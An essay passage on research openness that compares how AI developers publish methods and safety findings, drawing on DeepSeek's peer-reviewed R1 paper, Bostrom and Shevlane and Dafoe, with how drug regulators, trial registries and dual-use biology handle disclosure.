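The Berkeley result was narrow, but it was independent evidence for DeepSeek's claim. Without a published method, outsiders can confirm that a model scores well, but they can't confirm why.

Publication also saves researchers from repeating each other's work. DeepSeek's method simplifies one that OpenAI published in 2017, and Guo and colleagues also build on Google's research into getting models to reason step by step. This is a fair example of cumulative science, but it also meant that American companies helped a Chinese competitor, so people who agree about the facts can still disagree about whether it was good.

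The argument for publishing is stronger for safety techniques. If a company finds a better way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model and tells nobody, it protects only its own models. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of managing the risks of open-weight models needs openness about research, methods and evaluations, and that releasing weights isn't enough.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that outsiders help safety research more than they help capability research. He points out that developers get less objective feedback about safety than about capability, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outsiders can correct that bias. They may also care more about safety, which benefits everyone, than about improving one company's product.

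Publishing also helps people anticipate advances in AI. A government has a better chance of preparing if it knows what AI systems can do and roughly when to expect the next advance. But Bostrom notes that this requires openness only about plans and capabilities; a ministry planning for job losses, for example, doesn't need the training code.

### Bostrom on the near and the long term

Safety researchers have long disagreed about openness. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) describes the disagreement and says it is justified to fear that power over advanced AI will be concentrated in a few hands. Bostrom shares some of that concern, but he thinks openness could make the most dangerous period of AI development harder to manage.

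By "openness" he usually means releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. In the near term he expects this to do more good than harm, because it lets more people use existing techniques at little extra cost. The medium term is less clear, since companies may invest less in research if rivals can copy the results immediately. He therefore separates a rule that forces every developer to be open, whose effect on progress he finds ambiguous, from one developer's own decision to publish more, which he thinks would probably speed progress up. (Publishing also helps a company recruit, because good researchers want to build a reputation.)

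Bostrom's long-term worry is a race to build AI systems far more capable than people. If every developer knows the same algorithms, the leaders will be closer together. He imagines a system that needs six months of safety work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still finish first, but one with a three-month lead may skip it, or do it and lose to a competitor that skipped it.

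Current leads look more like the second case. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and the leading closed developers may be even closer to one another. Keeping methods more secret might widen these gaps, but it would do less to slow rivals who can find the same methods themselves.

A close race also makes it harder for developers to adopt a safety measure that slows a system down. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it without falling behind.

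Bostrom also questions the idea Huang put forward in Paris that many AI systems could keep a dangerous one in check. Developers who draw on the same published methods and code may build similar systems with the same flaw. Openness could therefore increase the number of systems that could act as checks while making them less independent of one another.

He thinks openness makes it less likely that one developer monopolises the benefits of AI. But if everyone shares the same knowledge and only one insight is missing, a small group could find it and overtake much larger rivals.

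How much these dangers matter depends partly on whose interests count. Nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people alive today could gain a great deal if advanced AI arrived sooner and extended lives. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care much more about avoiding a permanent catastrophe than about a few years' delay.

Bostrom reaches a different verdict on each kind of openness:

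- Openness about science and source code is useful now but could be harmful close to the arrival of very advanced AI, because it would tighten the race.
- Openness about safety techniques seems "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much about other things.
- Openness about capabilities helps society prepare, but might intensify the race.
- Openness about goals and governance is generally good, because developers have less reason to cut corners if they trust that they would benefit from a rival's success.

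A developer could try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing its science early and stopping later. Bostrom points out that if a developer can stop publishing whenever it likes, its openness doesn't guarantee that it will share advanced AI.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a piece of research increases or reduces deliberate misuse, a narrower question than Bostrom's. They leave out the economic and scientific benefits, so a paper could increase misuse and still be worth publishing.

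Publication helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from each other. It also helps them less if they can't understand the research, or would still need a lot of money and other expertise to use it. Defenders benefit if they learn something new from the research and it leads more people to work on a protection. A workable protection also has to exist, and people have to be able to adopt it at a reasonable cost.

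A company can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users over the internet. Flaws in locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The simplest complete fix was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks in buildings all over the world.

Publication most helps people who are capable enough to use the research but not capable enough to have produced it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A published scientific insight is most useful to strong research teams that had narrowly missed it, while code helps weaker teams and model weights help people who can't afford the training.

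Researchers often defend publishing a risky paper by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This approach also avoids the problem of the moving baseline.

The factors lead to quite different conclusions about a safety finding and a capability method. The safety finding is O'Brien and colleagues' result that removing dangerous biology from the training data makes that knowledge hard to restore, and the capability method is DeepSeek's.

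| Factor | Filtering training data | R1's training method |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Probably, but most have little use for it | Some states would; smaller groups probably wouldn't |
| Can attackers use it? | Indirectly, because a tool that finds dangerous documents can also help someone collect them | Yes, with a base model, checkable problems and enough chips |
| Does it tell defenders something new? | Yes, especially the details that make it work | Less so for the largest companies, since OpenAI had already released a reasoning model |
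| Does it lead to a protection? | It is a partial protection itself | Not directly, although better models can help security teams |
| Can the protection spread? | Fairly easily, since few developers train large models, but only to new models | Defenders would have to build and spread their own |

The case for publishing the filtering method is strong. A cautious researcher might describe the method in full but give only other developers the program that recognises dangerous documents.

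Publishing R1's method is harder to judge. Few criminals would train a reasoning model from scratch when they can download R1, so the paper probably added little to the direct misuse that the weights already made possible. The paper was more useful to other AI companies. Shevlane and Dafoe's test doesn't count that effect, because they leave out structural risks from the spread of technology. Bostrom's argument about racing therefore has to be weighed separately.

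Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and companies can't easily change people's habit of recognising each other by voice.

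Detection tools don't fully solve this problem. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help people learn to detect such articles. When the team discarded the articles its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker with a free copy of the detector could do the same. The argument about social habits applies less well to hacking, where AI often finds flaws that programmers can repair.

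### From GPT-2 to Google DeepMind's delays

When Bostrom wrote his paper, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that OpenAI then used for its GPT models.

OpenAI made its first widely debated exception in February 2019. It published a paper on GPT-2 but held back the weights of the larger versions, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It then released those versions in stages, ending with the largest in November.

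OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. Researchers in that field often tell a software company about a flaw before they tell the public, so that the company has time to repair it. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two Brown University master's students who replicated GPT-2 and released their version, objected that software delays often last only about a month. But a month is enough for software because someone is writing a repair, whereas nobody could issue a repair that would protect readers from convincing fake text.

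The Brown students wanted to show that withholding the weights was futile when an attacker could easily make a similar model. Their argument was reasonable for GPT-2, whose method was public and whose training cost tens of thousands of dollars, but it applies less to a frontier model that costs hundreds of millions to train. Publishing the method of such a model would help large competitors much more than it would help students or most criminals.

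Richard Socher, then Salesforce's chief scientist, at first criticised OpenAI's delay on the grounds that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published a language model in full, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that they were a reason for more openness. Shevlane and Dafoe think the debate relied too heavily on ideas from computer security, where that argument is usually more convincing.

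By March 2023 OpenAI was withholding methods as well as weights. Its technical report on GPT-4 gave many test results but left out the model's size and design, the computing power used, and how the company assembled the data and trained the model. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point.

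In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had also become more restrictive, introducing tougher internal reviews and a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. One employee said the laboratory had blocked a paper that compared Google's Gemini model unfavourably with its rivals. Delaying papers for competitive reasons could still slow a dangerous race. Blocking unflattering results about a company's own model is much harder to defend, because outsiders need those results to judge the model.

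### What developers publish in 2026

Closed developers now publish much more about their models' risks than about how they make the models. Two examples are OpenAI's study of gpt-oss and Anthropic's admission about Claude Opus 4.6 and weapons programmes. Neither company publishes the size of its flagship model or enough about the model's training for others to repeat it.

Companies also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these efforts are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law.

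The leading open-weight developers publish more about their methods, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek did with R1, but they keep most of their training data private. They also disclose some findings about risk, such as Moonshot's hacking scores for K3.1 Pro.

Closed developers are open about safety and somewhat open about capabilities, but secretive about science and code, which is close to what Bostrom recommended for the later stages of AI development. A company would also do this to protect its sales while reassuring its customers, so the pattern is weak evidence about motives. A better test is whether a company publishes safety findings that make its own product look bad. Anthropic partly passed this test with its admission about Opus 4.6. Google DeepMind failed it at least once, if the Financial Times's source is right.

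### The peer review of DeepSeek-R1

*Nature* published the R1 paper on 17 September 2025 after independent experts examined it, along with a file on the review. R1 was the first major language model to go through formal peer review, according to Macau Post Daily's *DeepSeek’s R1 sets benchmark as first peer-reviewed major AI LLM*.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek made two main kinds of change in response to the referees' comments. It toned down descriptions that made the model sound human, and it clarified technical details, including the kinds of data it had used and how safe the model was. The first change was only partly successful, because the published paper still describes an "aha moment", when the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often while checking its work.

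The details about safety are more useful. Guo and colleagues report training a separate model to score R1's answers for safety, using 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. They also acknowledge that R1's reasoning ability can make a harmful plan more workable if someone gets past its refusals. A supplement covers safety tests in several languages and attempts to trick the model into giving harmful answers. The supplement also disclosed for the first time that R1's training had cost about $294,000, excluding the much higher cost of the base model.

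Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the referees, told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve its algorithms (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*). He also thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the model.

Outsiders could not trace R1's abilities back to its full training data because DeepSeek released only samples from the later stages. This matters to a dispute with OpenAI, which said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces DeepSeek's answer that the base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately add such material in the final phase of pre-training. That is plausible,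 since the web contained a lot of such text by then, but checking it would require the full training data.

*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a researcher in AI governance, questions both the review and the claims that R1 was innovative and low-cost. It calls for compulsory documentation of training data and independent audits.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually describe how they tested their models in a system card, which they publish themselves without journal review. A company can ask outsiders to comment on its tests, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, but it chooses the reviewers and decides which advice to follow. At a journal, the editor chooses the referees and can reject the paper if the answers to their comments aren't good enough. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, another of R1's referees, told Nature that unless developers share much of their process, "it becomes very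 hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not".

System cards have the advantage of speed, since a company can publish one on the day it releases a model, in time for customers to read it before they start using the product. The referees of the *Nature* paper on R1 could have kept it out of the journal, but they had no power to delay the model, whose weights DeepSeek released in January 2025. By the time the paper appeared eight months later, people had downloaded the model more than 10.9 million times.

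## How open medical research is

The referees of DeepSeek's R1 paper could not delay the model's release, and a medical journal's referees can't keep a drug off the market either. A regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, decides whether a drug can be sold. The FDA sees far more evidence than any journal does, and much of it never becomes public.

One example is olaparib, a cancer drug that AstraZeneca sells as Lynparza, which has been through every stage of this process. It works best on tumours with a fault in BRCA1 or BRCA2, two genes that normally help cells repair their DNA. Olaparib blocks another way of repairing DNA, and a cell that has lost both repair methods usually dies.

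| Stage | What the public can see | What only a regulator or committee sees | What the company keeps secret from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | The molecule, a way to make it and its proposed uses | Nothing further | Unpatented know-how, most failed compounds |
| Permission to test on people | Usually very little | Animal results, the full trial plan, consent forms | Manufacturing details |
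| Trials, phases 1 to 3 | A registry entry for most phase 2 and 3 trials | Results by group while the trial is running | Data on individual patients |
| Journal publication | The article, sometimes with the trial plan | Nothing further | Most of the data behind the article |
| Approval | The approved uses and the FDA's reviews, with parts blacked out | Data on individual patients, the full application | The exact manufacturing process |
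| After sale | Reports of side effects, new warnings | Full case files | Some internal analyses |

### Genes in public, genes in private

The most open research behind drugs like olaparib concerns the genes themselves. In February 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read all human DNA, met in Bermuda and agreed on rules for sharing their data, known as the Bermuda Principles. Laboratories would automatically put any stretch of sequence longer than 1,000 DNA letters online for anyone to use, preferably within 24 hours. Scientists normally release data when they publish a paper, which can be years after they collect it, so the laboratories were giving up a head start over other researchers.

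The laboratories sequencing the human genome agreed to release their data early because they had divided the work among themselves and each needed to know what the others had finished. Early release also made it harder for anyone to patent the genes. The agreement was easy to enforce because a few large laboratories did most of the work, and their funders required prompt release.

Myriad Genetics, an American company, patented the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes and used the patents to stop other American laboratories from testing patients for mutations, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that nobody can patent natural DNA. In 2004 it also stopped adding the mutations it found to a public database and kept its records of them as a trade secret. Doctors use such records to tell harmful mutations from harmless ones.

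The economist Heidi Williams measured the effect of such restrictions. Celera, a private rival of the Human Genome Project, sequenced some genes first and limited their use until the public project sequenced them again, at most about two years later. Williams reported in 2013 that those genes had led to 20 to 30% less research and product development than comparable genes that were public from the start.

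This is strong evidence that openness speeds up research, but it isn't evidence about safety. A human gene sequence can't harm someone the way a drug can, and the sequence of a dangerous virus would be a harder case. Even with human DNA, scientists now restrict access to much of the data on individual patients, because a genome can identify the person it came from.

### Before the first patient

To patent a drug, the inventor has to describe the molecule well enough for another chemist to make it, and patent offices normally publish the application after 18 months. In return, nobody else may sell the drug for about 20 years from filing. Rivals could therefore read how to make olaparib long before they were free to sell it. They couldn't read what its makers had learned but not patented, such as how to produce millions of identical tablets.

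Before testing a drug on people in the United States, a company sends the FDA its animal results, its manufacturing details and a plan for the first trial. The trial can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The FDA keeps the file confidential.

An ethics committee also has to approve the trial. Its members ask whether the risks are reasonable, whether the researchers are choosing participants fairly, and whether the consent form tells people what they are agreeing to. American law has required such reviews since the 1970s, after the press revealed that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. The committee can demand changes or refuse permission, but it usually meets in private, and outsiders rarely learn what it objected to.

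### While a trial is running

Researchers use phase 1 trials to find a safe dose in a small number of people, phase 2 trials to look for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials to compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The phase 1 trial of olaparib, published in 2009, enrolled 60 people with advanced cancer, and tumours shrank only in those with BRCA mutations.

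Most phase 2 and 3 trials appear in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government runs. Each entry describes the treatment, the number of patients and the main outcome the researchers will measure. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that American law exempts phase 1 drug trials from registration. The public may therefore never hear of a drug that fails at that stage.

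Researchers don't publish a trial's results while it is still running, because patients on the placebo might leave if they learned that the drug seemed to be working, which would ruin the comparison. But someone has to notice if the drug is killing people, so large trials have an independent monitoring committee that can see each group's results while the company and the doctors cannot. The committee can recommend stopping the trial. In a prostate cancer trial of niraparib, a drug similar to olaparib, researchers ended testing early in patients without the relevant mutations because the drug was so unlikely to help them.

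### Approval and sale

AstraZeneca first asked the FDA to approve olaparib based on a phase 2 trial in ovarian cancer. In the patients with BRCA mutations, the drug had cut the risk of disease progression by 83%. FDA staff doubted that anyone could reproduce this result, because the control group had done unusually badly, according to AJMC's *FDA Questions the Efficacy of Astra's PARP Inhibitor in Ovarian Cancer Treatment* (2014). The agency's outside advisers voted 11–2 to wait for a larger trial, as BioCentury's *Olaparib regulatory update* reports.

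The FDA holds these advisory meetings in public and posts the documents, but it calls them for only a small share of new drugs and doesn't have to follow the advice. In December 2014 it approved olaparib for a different group, women with BRCA mutations whose ovarian cancer had been treated with at least three courses of chemotherapy.

After the FDA approves a drug, it publishes its scientists' reviews with the trade secrets removed. These reviews contain the agency's own analysis of the trials, including trials the company never published.

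Safety monitoring continues after approval, because rare or slow-developing harms may only appear once many people have taken a drug. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to a public FDA database, which the agency has updated daily since August 2025. Applied Clinical Trials (2025) notes that the reports are voluntary and sometimes inaccurate. They also can't show how often a side effect occurs, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. Trials that continue after approval can be more informative. In 2022 and 2023, companies and the FDA withdrew or narrowed six ovarian cancer uses of olaparib and two similar drugs, because four randomised trials had suggested that the drugs might shorten some patients' lives. The 2014 use of olaparib was one of those withdrawn.

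### What the regulator found and the journal article did not show

Medical journals' reviewers are usually unpaid and see the researchers' manuscript but not the patients' records. In an experiment at the *British Medical Journal*, recounted on the medical blog Science-Based Medicine, 300 reviewers read a short paper containing eight deliberate errors. The median reviewer found two, nobody found more than five, and 20% found none.

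If each reviewer has a 75% chance of missing a particular error, which is the median rate, three independent reviewers would all miss it about 42% of the time (0.75³). Science-Based Medicine replies that the journal had chosen its reviewers badly. That is possible, but even an excellent reviewer can't find a problem in data they haven't received.

That limit mattered for olaparib in prostate cancer. The phase 3 trial PROpel gave 796 men with advanced disease a standard drug plus either olaparib or a placebo. The median time before scans showed the cancer growing was 25 months with olaparib and 17 without it. The cancer progressed at about two thirds the rate in men on olaparib as in the others (a hazard ratio of 0.66). AstraZeneca asked to sell the combination for all such patients, of whom there are about 45,000 new ones in the United States each year.

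FDA scientists split the results by BRCA status. They presented what they found to the agency's advisers in April 2023, in slides by Weinstock (2023), *Olaparib plus Abiraterone for Patients with Metastatic Castration-resistant Prostate Cancer*, and colleagues:

| Patients | Number | Hazard ratio for progression | Hazard ratio for death (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRCA mutation found | 85 | 0.24 | 0.30 (0.15–0.60) |
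| BRCA status uncertain | 284 | 0.66 | 0.73 (0.52–1.03) |
| No mutation in blood or tumour | 427 | 0.85 | 1.06 (0.81–1.39) |

A small group of men benefited greatly, which improved the trial's average result. Men who tested negative twice, over half the trial, may have gained little or nothing. Olaparib also has serious side effects. Across the trial, 18% of men taking it needed a blood transfusion, compared with 4% of the others, and 9% had blood clots in their veins, compared with 3.5%.

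The figure of 1.06 doesn't prove that olaparib shortened anyone's life, since the range runs from a moderate benefit to a substantial harm. The researchers also hadn't planned a formal analysis by BRCA status, and people who split a trial into enough groups will find a bad result in one of them by chance. But the FDA had reasons to expect this one. Similar drugs had shown the same pattern in other trials, and the agency's view was that the company had to show the drug worked in the patients it wanted to treat. The advisers agreed, and the FDA approved the combination only for men with BRCA mutations. (European regulators had approved it for a much broader group a few months earlier, so regulators who have access to the data can still disagree.)

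A 2018 conversation between the FDA and AstraZeneca also became public only at that meeting, so a journal reviewer would have had no access to it. The FDA had discouraged the company from seeking early approval of the combination based on a smaller trial, and the company had acknowledged that it needed to assess how mutations affected the benefit. PROpel still didn't balance its two groups by BRCA status.

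A team at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences argues that such cases form a pattern. *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data* (Craven, 2025) summarises the team's comparison of journal articles with FDA reviews for three cancer drugs. The team writes that the problem with olaparib was "indiscernible in the published report". This may be partly because the first article on PROpel came out in 2022, before the final survival figures. For the lung cancer drug sotorasib, the FDA found several sources of bias, including scan readings by the trial's own doctors that favoured the drug, but the articles had mentioned only one, patients dropping out early. For the third drug, a cell therapy for blood cancer, the FDA drew attention to early deaths that the articles hadn't made clear.

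The team picked three drugs that the FDA had already questioned in public, so its comparison can't show how often this happens.

### Trials that went missing

Antidepressant trials give a better estimate. Companies applying to sell a drug have to give the FDA the results of all their phase 2 and 3 trials of it, so the agency's files can show what the journals should contain. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared these files with the journals for 74 studies of 12 drugs, involving 12,564 patients.

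| FDA's verdict on the study | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

Of the 51 published studies, 48 (94%) seemed to favour the drug tested. The FDA judged that 38 of the full set of 74 (51%) did. The published studies also made the drugs' effect look 32% larger than it was in the full set. The drugs still did better than placebo across all 74 studies, but doctors and patients were weighing side effects against an overstated benefit.

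Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing papers or journals had rejected them. It is harder to blame the journals alone for the 11 studies that were published as if their results were positive. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes one way this can happen: the published analyses often left out people who had dropped out, for example because the drug wasn't helping them, whereas the analyses for regulators had to count them.

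Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants and found that reporting had improved a good deal, though negative trials were still often missing or misreported. Journal articles accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones. That is 47% of the negative trials, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six other negative trials were never published. The remaining two had each failed, but the company pooled them and published the result as a single success, using a different statistical method for patients who dropped out.

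### The duty to register and report

Companies could hide a failed trial because outsiders didn't know it existed. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of concealing trials in which its antidepressant Paxil had failed to help children and might have increased suicidal thoughts. The company settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to post its results online.

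In September 2004, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance. The rule took effect in July 2005 and worked quickly, with registrations rising by 73% in five months. The threat was serious because researchers want to publish in these journals, and the editors could carry it out without a new law. Registration also makes it possible to catch researchers who change their main outcome after seeing the data. But the rule gives researchers no reason to report a trial that they don't want to publish.

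In 2007, Congress passed a law requiring the sponsors of many clinical trials to post a summary of their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of collecting the main data. The detailed rules did not take effect until 2017.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials they could identify with results due by September 2019. Researchers had reported results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%) and at all for 2,686 (63.8%). The journalist Charles Piller found a similar on-time rate of 44.7% in a separate investigation, cited in *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017*.

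Half of the trials had reported within 59 days of the deadline, so many of the late results were only a little late. Companies had a better record than universities and hospitals, and the US government had the worst, with 31.4% of the trials it sponsored reported on time. Commercial secrecy therefore can't be the whole explanation for the failure to report on time. Some of it is probably due to neglect by people who gain nothing from filling in the forms.

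The FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the reporting requirement had no results in the registry. The most comparable figure from DeVito and colleagues is 36.2%, so reporting may have improved, but the two counts selected trials differently. The FDA's figure also leaves out trials that reported late. On 30 March 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily.

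The FDA asks for overdue trial results, but the law also allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, as RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* notes. For a trial a year overdue, the fine could reach $3.65 million. By 2022 the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines, according to Turner and Cipriani's team, who blame a lack of political will.

Even a poorly enforced duty to report results seems to increase reporting. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* gives a reporting rate of 77% for trials covered by a legal or funder's mandate, compared with 46% for a sample of 1,091 trials at seven universities, many of which had no mandate. These were different kinds of trial, so the mandate may not account for the whole difference. Five years after they ended, 19% of the university trials had no public results,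 not even a conference poster.

### The fight over the Tamiflu data

Outsiders can learn from a registry summary that a trial took place and roughly what it found, but they need more detail to check the finding. For each trial, a company writes the regulator a clinical study report, which can run to thousands of pages and includes the full plan, the methods and detailed tables of results. Researchers fought for years to get these reports for Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments had stockpiled at great expense in case of a pandemic.

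Much of the case for stockpiling Tamiflu rested on a 2003 analysis of ten trials, which concluded that the drug reduced complications such as pneumonia. Only two of the ten had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. In 2009, reviewers from Cochrane, an international network that pools the results of medical trials, asked the manufacturer, Roche, for the other eight, but it at first declined.

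Roche later provided about 3,200 pages, and in 2011 the European Medicines Agency, the European Union's drug regulator, released tens of thousands more under freedom of information rules. In *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, the reviewers write that they found serious side effects in trials whose published papers hadn't reported any. They also learned for the first time how many trials there had been. Roche handed over the full reports in 2013.

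The Cochrane review then concluded that Tamiflu shortened flu symptoms by less than a day and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. A later Roche-funded analysis also put the benefit at about a day, but reported fewer hospital admissions. According to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, which uses the drug's generic name, the two sides differ partly over which patients to count. The Cochrane reviewers counted everyone who had received the drug for a flu-like illness, which suits a doctor who prescribes without a test. The Roche-funded researchers also looked separately at people with confirmed flu, which suits a hospital that tests first, and found the benefit only in them.

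Access to the reports therefore didn't settle whether Tamiflu was worth buying, but it let both sides argue from the same trials. Governments should have been able to do that before they bought the drug.

The EMA began publishing clinical study reports for newly approved drugs in 2016. It suspended most of this work in 2018, when it was moving from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it in 2023. The FDA still doesn't routinely publish the reports, though its own reviews include some of the same information.

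### Rejection letters

Until recently the FDA published almost nothing about drugs it had turned down. When it rejects an application, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems. Companies could describe these letters to investors as they liked, and a 2015 FDA analysis found that their descriptions left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters* (2025).

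In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters in a public database. All of them concerned drugs that it had since approved, and most were already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). The FDA took a bigger step in September 2025, when it released 89 letters about products that were still under review or that companies had withdrawn. The public had never had access to such letters (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency, Act II*). The FDA also promised to release future letters promptly, with trade secrets blacked out.

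In April 2026 a law firm acting for an unnamed drugmaker petitioned the FDA to stop publishing rejection letters. It argued that the agency had failed to black out sensitive details, and that one letter had given competitors "a roadmap" to approval. The firm also argued that publishing a letter about a drug that nobody knew was under review may break the FDA's own rules. BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026) explains that these rules treat even the existence of an application as confidential.

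The complaint about competitors is partly reasonable, because a company that has paid for a failed trial doesn't want to teach its rivals for free. But those rivals may otherwise repeat the mistake, exposing more patients to a treatment that somebody already knows has failed. The petitioner asked that companies be allowed to see a letter and propose deletions before the FDA publishes it. This would meet much of the objection but would delay publication somewhat.

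The FDA paused the releases that April, then posted 14 more letters on 10 July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused* (2026). It has proposed a rule to strengthen the policy's legal basis. In November, however, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency seemed to have stopped the releases again. If it has, a company whose drug the FDA rejects can again decide how much of the reason to disclose.

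## Restrictions on publishing dangerous biology

Drug companies and regulators keep trial data confidential mainly to protect patients' privacy and trade secrets. Some biologists, by contrast, must decide whether to withhold a result because somebody could use it to start an epidemic. Biologists call such work dual-use research because the same results can be used for good or harm. For fifty years, governments and scientists have mostly dealt with it by restricting experiments, and have seldom restricted publication.

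### The Asilomar meeting

In 1973 biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. A group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for an international moratorium, according to Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar*. The call had no legal force, but researchers largely respected it.

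About 140 people, most of them biologists, then met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They were to review the science and discuss how to deal with its potential hazards, according to the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. They agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers matched the containment to the risk. The safest experiments needed only ordinary precautions, while riskier ones needed special laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The participants wanted a few experiments postponed.

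These principles became the model for the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years, as experience suggested most of the experiments were safer than feared. It is only now preparing to replace them. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes a policy that would cover all biological hazards and cut paperwork for low-risk work.

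Researchers kept publishing their results throughout. They were worried about accidents, and the organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda. Publishing made sense given that concern, because a sealed laboratory contains an organism whether or not the work is published. But containment doesn't protect against a reader who repeats the experiment to do harm.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 two teams funded by the NIH altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*.

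The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended withholding key details because it feared that someone could use them to create and release a highly dangerous virus, according to *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Under the board's plan, the journals would print redacted papers and only selected scientists would receive the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The board could only advise, but the journals agreed to delay publication.

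In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to such experiments, to allow time for discussion. It lasted a year.

The plan for redacted papers was hard to carry out. Somebody would have had to choose scientists in many countries, send them the details and stop them from passing these on. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in Malta before the board was involved, and some people had already read the manuscripts. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication, partly because no system for limited sharing existed.

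The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's manuscript in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). Members had also heard from flu experts and seen unpublished epidemiological data and security information, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012). Fouchier had made clear that his virus was less deadly than early reports implied, since the ferrets that caught it through the air had not died.

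CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the board still had concerns about misuse but said the new information had changed its "risk-benefit calculation". The board found nothing in the revised papers that would "immediately enable misuse", according to a BBC report quoted by KFF, a health policy organisation. This reassurance is fairly narrow, because it doesn't cover what a skilled group could do with the papers after a few years of work.

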